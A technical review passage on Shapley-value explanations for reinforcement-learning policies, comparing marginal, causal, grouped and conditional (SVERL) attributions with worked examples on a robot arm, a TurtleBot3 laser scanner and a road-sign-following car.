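The model that reads only $x_2$ has an average output of 2.5. In the causal calculation, setting $x_1$ to 8 makes $x_2$ equal to 4, so the output rises to 4 whichever input is set first. Setting the other input then adds nothing, and each input gets half of the 1.5 increase. In general, the causal values transfer half of the derived input's credit, $\beta(x_2-2.5)/2$, to the input it is computed from. They transfer nothing in the other direction, so a model that reads only $x_1$ has the same causal and KernelSHAP values.

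For the arm, the joint angles correspond to $x_1$ and the distances to $x_2$. Replacing KernelSHAP with causal values should therefore move credit from the distances to the joint angles, even if the network ignores the joint angles. Finding this pattern on the real arm would confirm that the program applied the ordering, but we would learn very little from it about what the network had learned.

Causal values also depend on how the policy acts in off-distribution states. Suppose the cart's second tilt reading were computed from its first. The amplifying policy, $5x_1-4x_2$, would then have causal values of (3, −2), between KernelSHAP's (5, −4) and the conditional (0.5, 0.5). To find $v(\{2\})$, the causal calculation sets the second reading to +1 and draws the first at random, so half the time it runs the policy on the impossible state (−1, 1). *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs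 Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls this kind of problem "causal reversion", because the calculation sets an effect to its observed value without also setting its cause.

Asymmetric values avoid that state because sensor 1 always joins first. They give (1, 0) to every policy that balances the pole, including one that reads only sensor 2. The same paper objects that a cause can never get credit for what it achieves together with its effects if it always joins before them.

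Lee and colleagues developed RelShap to keep only the filled-in states that satisfy known rules. In their loan example, an applicant's age determines a second input, life stage. KernelSHAP combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older" and gave life stage the largest attribution, +0.2299, whereas RelShap gave it 0.

They also built a model whose output depends only on age for possible applicants but includes an arbitrary term for impossible combinations. The rule was broken in 31.8% of coalitions for KernelSHAP, 4.8% for conditional values, 5.1% for ManifoldShap and none for RelShap. Only RelShap always ranked age first, however large the arbitrary term was. The test shows that enforcing an exact rule keeps impossible inputs out better than estimating a distribution does. But Lee and colleagues assume, as Taufiq and colleagues did when testing ManifoldShap, that the right answer ignores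 the model's behaviour on those inputs.

The geometry of an arm supplies such a rule, and enforcing it would avoid the Gaussian approximation. But, as with ManifoldShap, excluding every impossible state again gives credit to inputs the model doesn't read. In the example with whole numbers, $x_1$ can only be 7 or 8 when $x_2=4$, so the attributions for a model that reads only $x_1$ would be (2, 1.5) instead of (3.5, 0).

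An engineer would also have to write the rules by hand. RelShap can search the data for them, but it accepts that one input determines another if each value of the first occurs with only one value of the second. With continuous sensor readings, almost every pair of inputs would pass that test. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules before applying them and warn that a false rule would distort the explanation.

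### Pushing, grasping and pulling

For each moment and method, Remman and colleagues plotted how much each input raised or lowered each of the four actions relative to that action's average.

In the first moment, from episode 1, the arm is pushing the lever with its gripper closed. Under both methods, the gripper opening matters least for moving the joints, and all inputs but one contribute to keeping the gripper closed. Both also give similar credit to the lever's current and target angles, although causal SHAP gives the current angle slightly less than KernelSHAP does. The main difference is that causal SHAP gives more credit to the joint angles and KernelSHAP gives more to the distances.

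The second moment, from episode 3, is the time step at which the gripper grasps the lever. The gripper opening is no longer the least important input, presumably because the arm is about to pull and has to hold on. Causal SHAP again tends to give the joint angles more credit than KernelSHAP does, but the elbow angle gets about the same credit under both methods, and KernelSHAP gives the wrist angle more credit for action 3, which moves the wrist. The methods disagree most about the lever's angle. KernelSHAP gives it substantial credit, whereas under causal SHAP it has the lowest attribution of all eight inputs. Remman and colleagues call this "curious", since grasping the lever depends on where it is.

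Just afterwards, the arm pulls the lever towards the target, and the contrast between distances and joint angles is clearest. Under KernelSHAP, the distances $d_x$ and $d_z$ account for more than half of the total attribution size for actions 1, 2 and 4. They are two of eight inputs, so an equal split would give them a quarter. Causal SHAP again attributes more to the joint angles.

### Do the joint angles deserve the credit?

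Remman and colleagues argue that the policy needs the joint angles because it can hardly move the joints without information about their positions. The joint angles and the distances both describe the gripper's position, but only the joint angles describe the arm's posture. The argument makes sense from an engineering standpoint, because the same gripper movement requires different joint movements in different postures.

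However, the argument concerns what a good controller needs, and a trained network may use something else. If the lever's base moved during training, only the distances revealed its position, so the network may well have relied mainly on them. KernelSHAP's attributions are consistent with this. But causal values would shift credit to the joint angles whether or not the network relied mainly on the distances, so we cannot determine from the plots which inputs it used most. In a simulator, one could check by moving the lever's base while the arm stays still and recording how the commands change.

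The study has no independent measure of which inputs the network uses. The researchers judged the explanations against human intuition by looking at plots of three moments, two of them from the same episode and at most seconds apart. This supports the modest conclusion that causal explanations "can" agree better with intuition, but showing that they describe the policy more accurately would take much more evidence.

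Remman and colleagues acknowledge that the causal ordering is also partly wrong. It makes the joint angles influence the gripper opening, although a separate motor moves the fingers. Their program could not represent two inputs that both affect a third but not each other. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) describes a related method, do-SHAP, that takes a full causal graph and could represent such inputs, if every causal effect it needs can be worked out from the data.

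The other fault they name concerns the target angle. They expected the program to estimate from the data that the target has almost no link to the other inputs, and they took the target's similar attributions under both methods as a sign that it had. But the link may not be so weak. The policy moves the lever until its angle matches the target, and the starting angle must differ from the target by at least 0.4 radians. The 13 episodes also contain only 13 targets, so chance alone could produce a noticeable correlation between the target and the arm's position.

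Feedback through the policy causes two further problems that the paper does not discuss. The paper treats the three joint angles as influencing one another, but turning the shoulder does not bend the elbow. The angles are correlated largely because the policy coordinates them, so its earlier commands are a common cause of all three. Under the method's rules, fixing one joint angle should then leave the others unchanged.

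The other problem may explain the odd result for grasping. The ordering puts the lever's angle last, as an effect of the arm's position, but no single ordering fits the whole episode. This one is right while the arm pushes or pulls the lever. Before the gripper touches the lever, however, the arm cannot move it. The policy receives the lever's angle and steers the gripper towards it, so the arm's position at the moment of grasping depends largely on where the lever was. An ordering that reflected this would put the lever's angle before the joint angles, and would probably give it more credit.

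*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls the assumed order "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth". Its attributions on census data changed when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse ordering, so the paper also tests how attributions respond to small changes in the graph. Remman and colleagues report results for only one ordering. Rerunning the grasping example with the lever's angle ahead of the joint angles would show how much of the low attribution comes from the ordering.

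## A mobile robot with a laser scanner: attributing to groups of inputs

A causal ordering helps little with a laser scanner, because no beam's reading influences another's. The readings are correlated only because they share causes, the robot's position and its surroundings, so their causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones. Alternatively, several beams can be treated as a single player, so that they join or leave a coalition together.

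### SHAP on the TurtleBot3

The TurtleBot3 is a small wheeled robot whose laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) applies SHAP to a policy that drives a simulated TurtleBot3. Each episode starts in the middle of a walled room with four columns, and the robot must reach a random goal in the room. Remman and Lekkas trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards some randomness in the actions as well as high return.

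The policy has 182 inputs: 180 laser readings, the distance to the goal and the angle to it. Its two outputs set the forward speed and the turning speed. Remman and Lekkas made the first layer convolutional to exploit the correlation between neighbouring readings. This layer slides one set of 20 weights along the scan in steps of five readings and produces 35 numbers, which the later layers combine with the two goal inputs.

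Remman and Lekkas used Deep SHAP because it produced 14.5 explanations per second, compared with 0.44 for KernelSHAP. Deep SHAP approximates the marginal values without building mixed states. It runs the network on the current state and on background states, then passes the differences back through the layers by fixed rules. They do not state which background data they used, so a reader can't tell what average action the attributions start from.

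Some of the attributions made sense. As the robot drove between two columns, the readings from the left column pushed the turning speed to the right, and those from the right column pushed it to the left. When the goal was behind the robot, a column straight ahead lowered the forward speed. But the attributions for the outer walls were noisy, and they were especially large at the first step of every episode. The attributions could also change drastically from one step to the next. Remman and Lekkas leave the cause to future work.

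They suggest that the policy has memorised the room, since a policy that only avoided obstacles should respond most to the nearest ones. This is plausible because they trained it in only one room. But in a fixed room, the robot's position and heading determine the whole scan, so all 180 readings depend on three numbers. A network can spread its weights over such redundant inputs in many ways, and noisy attributions could reflect an arbitrary choice among them. Moving a wall in the simulator and recording how the commands change would test memorisation more directly.

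To make the display readable, Remman and Lekkas grouped nearby laser points with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points in dense regions, and coloured each cluster by its average attribution. They acknowledge that this could hide some of the complexity of the policy's decisions. Averaging also ignores the number of readings in a cluster. If 60 wall readings average −0.01 and six column readings average −0.05, the column looks five times as important as the wall, even though the wall's total attribution of −0.6 is twice the column's −0.3.

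### What happens when some beams come from another moment

According to a robotics lecture from the University of Washington, laser beams are correlated when the angle between them is small and a large object is in front of them. The TurtleBot3 policy's readings are 2° apart. If a flat wall is 1 m away, the beam that meets it head-on reads 1 m and the next one reads 0.6 mm more. Even at 30° to the side, neighbouring readings differ by only about 25 mm. The manufacturer, ROBOTIS, gives the robot's real scanner a precision of ±3.5% at these distances, which is about ±40 mm at 30°. Most neighbouring beams on a wall therefore carry almost no separate information, except at the edge of an object, where the distance jumps.

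KernelSHAP does not account for this when it chooses coalitions. Suppose eight beams hit a column half a metre away, and in the background row the same beams hit a wall 2 m away. If the coalition contains every second beam, the mixed scan reads 0.5, 2, 0.5, 2 and so on, which describes a row of thin posts about 3.5 cm apart. Mixed scans are common because, when a coalition contains a random half of the 182 inputs, all eight beams are known or all eight are absent only about once in 150 draws. Real scans are mostly smooth, so training does little to constrain the network's output for these mixed scans, just as it did little when the cart's tilt sensors disagreed.

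Remman and Lekkas (2025) later found the same problem with another kind of explanation for the same robot, in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*. They looked for changes to a scan that would make a policy act differently. They asked what would make the robot reverse when it had a wall on either side and the goal ahead. An existing tool, DiCE, which changes each reading separately, returned a scan that looked like noise. Their own method, which places circles and rectangles in the scene and calculates what each beam would hit, returned a scene with an obstacle in front of the robot.

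### Treating a group as one player

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put whole groups of inputs into the Shapley formula in place of single inputs. Divide the inputs into $m$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_m$, let $M$ be the set of group numbers, and for a set $R$ of groups let $Q_R$ be all the inputs they contain. The value of group $j$ is

$$\phi_{G_j}=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup G_j)-v(Q_R)\bigr]$$

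The calculation never separates the members of a group. For example, if the pendulum's cosine and sine form one group, every mixed state lies on the unit circle.

Grouping also greatly reduces the computation. The TurtleBot3's 182 inputs form about $6\times10^{54}$ coalitions. Twelve sectors of 15 beams, plus one group for the two goal inputs, form 8,192 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all.

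Aas and colleagues earlier proposed calculating a value for every input and adding up the values within each group. To find the groups, they measured the dependence between each pair of inputs with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls when the other rises, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They then merged inputs into clusters step by step, using $1-|\tau|$ as the distance between two inputs. The distance between two clusters was the largest distance between an input in one and an input in the other.

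This study divided the 28 inputs of its mortgage model into 12 groups. KernelSHAP's values still differed from the conditional ones after they were summed within each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the study's combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

Owen values, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, give each input its own share while still respecting the groups. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give the formula for an input $i$ in group $j$:

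$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\ \sum_{T\subseteq G_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(|G_j|-|T|-1)!}{|G_j|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr]$$

The first fraction averages over the orders in which groups can arrive, and the second over the orders within the group of $i$. The result is the ordinary Shapley average restricted to orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. The Owen values in a group add up to the group's own Shapley value.

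None of these formulas specifies $v$, so *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) distinguishes marginal Owen values from conditional ones.

### Two beams and a goal

An invented robot shows how the methods differ. Two neighbouring beams, $b_1$ and $b_2$, always agree, reading 1 if the path is clear and 0 if it is blocked. A third input, $g$, is 1 if the goal is far away and 0 if it is near. The path is clear half the time and, independently, the goal is far half the time. In every state that can occur, the robot drives at speed 1 if the path is clear and the goal is far, and otherwise stands still.

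Take the state (1, 1, 1), with speed 1. The average speed is 1/4, so there is 3/4 to distribute. With the beams as one player, $v(\text{beams})=v(\text{goal})=\tfrac12$, because the unknown player has the favourable value half the time. The beams therefore get

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac38$$

and the goal gets 3/8 as well. This uses only real states, so the grouped values are (0.375, 0.375) for every policy that drives this way.

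The other methods also depend on what the policy does when the beams disagree. The second column of the table gives the robot's speed with the goal far away, first when only beam 1 is clear and then when only beam 2 is clear. Under all four policies, the robot stands still when the goal is near.

| Policy | Speeds when beams disagree | Individual $(b_1,b_2,g)$ | Summed (beams, $g$) | Owen $(b_1,b_2,g)$ |
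|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads beam 1 only | 1, 0 | (0.375, 0, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0, 0.375) |
| Needs both clear | 0, 0 | (0.208, 0.208, 0.333) | (0.417, 0.333) | (0.188, 0.188, 0.375) |
| Erratic | 9, 9 | (−0.167, −0.167, 1.083) | (−0.333, 1.083) | (0.188, 0.188, 0.375) |
| Amplifying, $(5b_1-4b_2)g$ | 5, −4 | (1.875, −1.5, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.375) | (1.875, −1.5, 0.375) |
| Any of them, conditional | not used | (0.167, 0.167, 0.417) | (0.333, 0.417) | (0.188, 0.188, 0.375) |

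Summing works for the amplifying policy because the errors in its two beam values cancel, but it fails for the erratic policy, where a clear path appears to slow the robot down. If $s$ is the sum of the two speeds in the second column, the two beam values sum to $(10-s)/24$, which can be any number.

The conditional values avoid the impossible states, but their sums still differ from the grouped values. The goal adds 1/2 if it joins after a beam has revealed that the path is clear, and 1/4 if it joins first. With two separate beams, it joins after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders, so it gets 5/12. With 180 identical beams, it would get almost 1/2, and the beams together would get only about 1/4. The total credit the wall gets therefore depends on how many beams hit it.

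The two beams' Owen values always sum to 0.375. But the marginal calculation still separates the beams within the pair, and their values under the amplifying policy are again 1.875 and −1.5.

### Owen values in the SHAP package

SHAP's PartitionExplainer computes Owen values over a binary tree of nested groups. According to the SHAP documentation, the total credit of a group of tightly dependent inputs does not depend on how they behave when their correlation is broken. The example is consistent with this, but the guarantee applies only to the group's total. For linear models, also according to the documentation, Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values, so the cart's attributions would still be (5, −4) under any grouping that reports each sensor separately.

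By default, SHAP's accompanying fill-in component builds the tree from correlations and fills in absent inputs from the background data, so the values are marginal. With a balanced tree, the running time grows with the square of the number of inputs. A newer tool, CoalitionExplainer, accepts user-defined groups. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which explains a house-price model with eight inputs, computing exact Shapley values for 99 houses took 10 seconds, and PartitionExplainer with a ready-made tree took 2.

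Without such nesting, Owen values can still take a lot of computation. For the TurtleBot3 with 13 groups, computing exact values for the 15 beams in one sector requires evaluating about 134 million coalitions.

### Dependence between groups, lost detail and the choice of groups

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, marginal and conditional group values are equal for any model. For summed values, their proof also requires the model to be a sum of separate functions, one for each group. The invented robot's groups are independent, but its speed depends on the path and the goal jointly, so the proof doesn't cover its summed values.

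Jullum and colleagues used simulations to measure how much summed and grouped conditional values differ when the conditions fail. They used ten Gaussian inputs in three or five groups. For linear models, the difference grew with the correlation. When they held the correlation within groups at 0.87, the difference stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was weak.

For a non-linear model with interactions between pairs of inputs in different groups, they report a large difference between the two methods even when all inputs are independent. The difference should be zero in that case, because both methods split each interaction equally between the two groups. Sampling error may be responsible, since they estimated every expectation from 1,000 random draws.

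Groups of inputs on a real robot are seldom independent. For example, the TurtleBot3's goal always lies inside the outer walls. If the scan and the goal are separate players, a marginal fill can still combine a wall half a metre ahead with a goal 3 m straight ahead, which puts the goal outside the room. In the invented example, if the path were clear exactly when the goal was far, the two groups would be as redundant as the cart's sensors, and their marginal values would be just as arbitrary. The conditional estimators can also fill in whole groups, which requires far fewer conditional distributions than filling in inputs individually.

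A group value also hides how the inputs in the group contribute. Jullum and colleagues explain a car-insurance model with 23 inputs in three groups. For one driver, the group "track record" considerably raised the predicted probability of a claim, but the group value doesn't separate the effect of his ten penalty points from that of his revoked licence. An engineer worried about a faulty beam would have the same difficulty, because the amplifying policy and the one that needs both beams clear have identical group values.

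The choice of groups also affects the values. In the example, making the beams two players instead of one raises the goal's conditional value from 0.375 to 0.417. Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard" for grouping and suggest comparing several groupings. An automatic method can also miss a group. Kendall's $\tau$, like ordinary correlation, can be zero for the cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle, so clustering by $\tau$ could put them in separate groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient, which also detects non-linear dependence.

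When the robot turns, a column moves from one set of beams to another, so fixed sectors will sometimes cut it in half. Clusters that follow the column, like those from DBSCAN, change from step to step, and explanations with different groups are hard to compare. For this reason, Aas and colleagues advise clustering the inputs once for the whole data set.

The players could instead be the objects. Leaving out a column would mean removing it from the scene and calculating what the beams that hit it would reach behind it, much as Remman and Lekkas calculate readings for the obstacles they add. Every scan would then describe a possible room. However, this requires a map of what lies behind each object, and the attributions would explain how the policy's action differs from its action in an empty room rather than from its average action.

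## A car following road signs: conditioning on the states the policy visits

Even with grouped inputs, a marginal fill can produce states that never occur. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced a framework for reinforcement learning that avoids such states by averaging only over states that the policy visits and that match the known inputs. They did so in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, after criticising earlier studies that had run the SHAP package on learned controllers.

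They object that these studies implicitly assumed independent state features, because the package offers only marginal approximations. TreeSHAP is a partial exception, but it works only for decision trees, and these controllers were neural networks. They also object that nobody had worked out what the resulting numbers mean for a system that acts repeatedly and collects rewards.

### SHAP on traffic lights, ships, drones and cars

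Some of the studies used KernelSHAP. In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained a network on real traffic data to choose among 11 light phases at a roundabout, and estimated how the road detectors affected its choices. In *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, Løver applied KernelSHAP to a policy that docks a ship. The criticism also applies to the lever study by Remman and colleagues, although they tested the independence assumption rather than overlooking it.

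*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) used DeepSHAP to explain a drone that steers by a depth image and six other readings, and *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used it to explain a controller for a power grid. The drone paper gives the conditional definition of SHAP values but then uses DeepSHAP, which approximates the marginal ones.

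The criticism can still apply to these studies, even though DeepSHAP never runs the network on a mixed state. For a linear policy, DeepSHAP returns exactly the marginal values. It would return (5, −4) for the cart's amplifying policy after running the policy only on the two real states, because the weights 5 and −4 already determine what the policy would do in the impossible ones.

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering came close to noticing the problem in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*. They trained a policy with seven inputs to control a car's speed, and built their explainer from the network using the method behind DeepSHAP. They decided to test the policy by driving the simulated car along new routes rather than by giving it random inputs, because training might not have covered some of the random combinations. But the marginal values that their explainer approximates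 depend on such combinations.

Two of the car's inputs are the next two speed limits. The second repeats the first unless the limit changes twice within 150 m, which never happened on the test route. The second limit's attributions stayed close to zero, so Liessner and colleagues judged it less important. Conditional values computed from the same route would have given both inputs identical attributions, because they were always equal.

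Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, state explicitly that SHAP assumes completely independent inputs and that this is often false for robots. They trained a decision tree with a linear formula in each of its 681 leaves to imitate a docking policy, and used the formulas to explain the policy. But they built their first training set from random combinations of inputs, so the tree also learned from the policy's output in states that may never occur.

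Researchers still explain controllers with SHAP. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used it alongside sensitivity and perturbation tests on a controller for industrial compressed air.

### Averaging over matching states

The framework's name is SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. To explain why a policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ in state $x$, it applies the conditional characteristic function to the probability of that action:

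$$v_a(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\sum_{x'}p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)\,\pi(a\mid x')$$

where $\pi(a\mid x')$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $x'$, and $p^{\pi}(x'\mid x_S)$ is the conditional steady-state distribution. In a small discrete problem, one can compute it by counting:

1. Run the policy and record how often it visits each state.
2. Keep only the states whose known inputs equal those of $x$.
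3. Rescale the frequencies of these states so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the probability of action $a$ over them, using the rescaled frequencies as weights.

Averaging probabilities also avoids the easy mistake of averaging the numeric labels of discrete actions. If 1 means left, 2 means straight on and 3 means right, the average of left and right is 2, or straight on, which the policy may never choose.

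The proof that this average is the closest policy to the original, in mean squared error, is short. Write $\mu(X_S)$ for the average and $g(X_S)$ for any other rule based on the known inputs. The error of $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(a\mid X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(a\mid X)-\mu(X_S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

The first part is the same for every $g$, and the second is zero only if $g$ equals $\mu$. KernelSHAP's marginal average is also a rule based on the known inputs, so it cannot be closer than $\mu$.

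Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional definition for this reason. If even the closest policy without some input acts very differently, the original policy must depend on the information in that input. However, the closest policy may not be sensible. For continuous actions, they average the mean action instead of a probability. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left in half of the matching states and on the right in the other half, the average command steers it straight into the obstacle.

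### Two junctions

Their main example is a car that follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. On every trip it passes two signs. The first points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. The car turns right, then left, and arrives, so each of the two states accounts for half of its visits.

Consider the right turn at the first sign. With neither input known, the probability of turning right is 0.5. If the direction is known to be "right", only the first state matches and the probability is 1. The same is true if the distance is known to be 10 miles. Each input therefore gets

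$$\phi=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

and the two shares add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1.

The marginal version also needs the car's behaviour at signs reading (right, 2) and (left, 10), which do not exist on its route. Let $u$ be the probability that it turns right at the sign (right, 2), and $w$ the probability that it turns right at (left, 10). Knowing only the direction then gives $\tfrac12(1+u)$, knowing only the distance gives $\tfrac12(1+w)$, and the attributions are

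$$\phi_{\text{direction}}=\tfrac14+\tfrac14(u-w),\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac14-\tfrac14(u-w)$$

A car that follows the arrows has $u=1$ and $w=0$, so its attributions are (0.5, 0). A car that has learned to turn right at 10 miles and left at 2 has $u=0$ and $w=1$, so its attributions are (0, 0.5). As with the cart's two sensors, the split depends entirely on states that never occur. But $u$ and $w$ are probabilities, so each attribution must lie between 0 and 0.5, whereas the cart's attributions had no limit. If the policy is a lookup table with entries for only the two real signs, $u$, $w$ and the marginal values are undefined.

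### Credit for a distance the car ignores

Beechey and colleagues say that the car follows the directions on the signs and that the distances are "not used by the agent". But they calculate a credit of 0.25 for distance, the same as for direction. The example thus illustrates the objection that conditional values give credit to inputs the policy does not read.

Before calculating these values, they compare two imaginary cars. Car A turns at random if it cannot see the arrow, while car B can find its way using either the arrow or the distance. Direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0 for car A, while each gets 0.25 for car B. Both cars drive the same route when they can see the whole sign, so SVERL gives both cars car B's values. The explanation therefore describes car A as able to find its way by distance alone, which it cannot do.

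They reply that networks tend to use every available input to some degree, so unread inputs are rare outside contrived examples. This may be so, but it only covers inputs with exactly zero influence, and the objection is just as strong for an input that the network barely reads. Suppose the vehicle with a radar and a camera gives the camera a weight of 0.01 instead of 0, so that its policy is $0.99x_1+0.01x_2$. With a correlation of 0.9 and both readings at 1, the camera's marginal value is 0.01 and its conditional value is 0.451, compared with a conditional value of 0.45 when the camera was unread.

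Beechey and colleagues also argue that a network's answer to an invalid state cannot be interpreted. This is a better argument, but whether it holds depends on the state. No pendulum angle has cosine 1 and sine 0.8, but anyone could put up a sign that points right and reads 2 miles. An engineer who wants to know whether the car reads distances could learn a lot from how it responds to such a sign. Beechey and colleagues leave the final choice to the user, and their framework also accepts the marginal definition.

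### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Some of the earlier studies explained a *value function* (the return an agent can expect from a state) instead of the policy. The 2023 paper uses a small grid, Gridworld-A, to show how misleading this can be. The grid is two squares wide and three high, with goals in both squares of the top row. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching a goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. The inputs are the coordinates $x$ and $y$, and the best action is always north.

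The agent visits the four lower squares equally often, so with no inputs known the expected return is 8.5. In the bottom-left square, learning $y$ lowers this to 8, whether or not $x$ is known, while learning $x$ changes nothing. The Shapley value of $y$ is therefore −0.5, only because the bottom row is further from the goal. Knowing $y$ doesn't harm the agent, which would go north and collect 8 even if it knew neither coordinate.

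Explanations of a value function can still help if the agent chooses its action by comparing expected returns. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) explained such an agent in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. Because Shapley values are linear, one can subtract the attributions for one action from those for another. In Gridworld-A, going north is worth exactly 1 more than going east in every square, so the −0.5 disappears from the difference. It remains when one compares north with south, because north is worth 1 more than south in the bottom row and 2 more in the middle row. Even then, the attribution describes how much more north is worth than south, not which action the agent picks.

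In 2023, Beechey and colleagues treated the value-function explanation mainly as a mistake. Their 2025 paper accepts it as an answer to a different question, and separates three things one might want to explain:

- Behaviour is the probability of an action. Its characteristic function is $v_a(S)$ above.
- An outcome is the return the agent actually collects. Here $v(S)$ is the expected return if the agent chooses its action from the known inputs every time it is in state $x$, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
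- A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by an observer. Here $v(S)$ is the average estimate over the matching states, and the agent's behaviour does not change.

The three questions have different answers in the road-sign example. Each step again gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. At the first junction, a left turn leads to another route of the same length. At the second, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

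| Sign | Quantity explained | Nothing known | One input known | Both known | Share of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (right, 10) | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (right, 10) | Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (right, 10) | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| (left, 2) | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (left, 2) | Return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| (left, 2) | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |

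The first sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect its return. The second sign determines both. Without the second sign, the car would turn the wrong way half the time, and its average return would be 4 instead of 9.

Noughts and crosses shows the opposite of Gridworld-A. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected return is 0 in every position and the prediction explanation gives every square zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block, the outcome explanation gives those two squares the most credit, because an agent that could not see them might lose.

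Partial knowledge can also make an agent perform worse. In a five-state grid from the 2025 paper, the agent must go east from square 1 and north from squares 2, 3 and 4. Squares 1 and 2 have the same $y$, and no other square has the same $x$ as square 1. In square 2, an agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7. If it learns only $y$, it might be in square 1, so the probability falls to 2/3 and the expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5. The outcome value of $y$ in square 2 is therefore negative, about −0.17, while that of $x$ is about 0.33.

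Outcome explanations again depend partly on states that the policy does not normally visit. The car normally never turns left at the first junction, but the calculation makes it turn left half the time when both inputs are unknown. The return of 8 then assumes that the car drives correctly on that route. If it took a wrong turn at the next junction and left the map, that trip would return −2, the average with nothing known would fall to 3, and each input's share would rise from 0 to 2.5. Unlike KernelSHAP's mixed states, these states are real places the car could reach, so its behaviour there is relevant. But finding out what it would do requires a simulator or a test drive, because recordings of normal trips do not include those states.

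### Small problems and changing routes

Beechey and colleagues test the framework on board games, small grids and a simulated taxi. The largest exact calculation is for Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, with 16 inputs, 65,536 coalitions and about 175,000 states. They describe this as the limit of what is feasible, but the Ant has 27 inputs and continuous states.

Beechey and colleagues judge the explanations mostly by whether they make sense to a person, and their taxi example shows how weak that test is. Their 2023 paper reports that the taxi's $x$ coordinate contributes little compared with $y$, and gives the plausible reason that an agent that knows only $x$ is more likely to try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, they acknowledged that they had accidentally swapped the two values. The reason they gave had covered only some of the coalitions, but it made the swapped values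 seem correct.

SVERL's attributions can also change when the policy's rule stays the same. Suppose the car always follows the arrows, and its trips now include a third sign, (right, 2), which it passes as often as the other two. The turn can no longer be inferred from a distance of 2 miles. At the sign (left, 2), the attributions for turning left change from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.58, 0.08), although the car responds to that sign exactly as before. KernelSHAP's values also change, from (0.5, 0) to (0.67, 0), because the average action has changed, but its attribution to distance remains 0.

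Such changes make it harder to compare two versions of a policy, because a difference in attributions may come from the network or from the roads it now drives on. An engineer could separate the two causes by recording states under one version and using them to explain both, but some of those states might be off-distribution for the other version.

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and predictions, each input's attributions average to zero over the steady-state distribution. On the original route, for example, direction contributes 0.25 to turning right at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Ranking the inputs therefore requires another summary, such as the average absolute value of their attributions.

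The 2025 paper defines the framework for continuous actions but gives no worked example, because that would require estimating the steady-state distribution over continuous states. Counting matching states works for road signs because many trips pass the same sign. A walking robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so explaining its policy requires a learned model of the states the policy visits instead.

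## Learning conditional explanations from an agent's experience

Modeling how often a robot visits each combination of joint angles is hard, but the conditional characteristic function requires only an average action for each coalition. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to predict that average directly from the states an agent visits. Their method, FastSVERL, then trains a second network to turn the averages into Shapley values.

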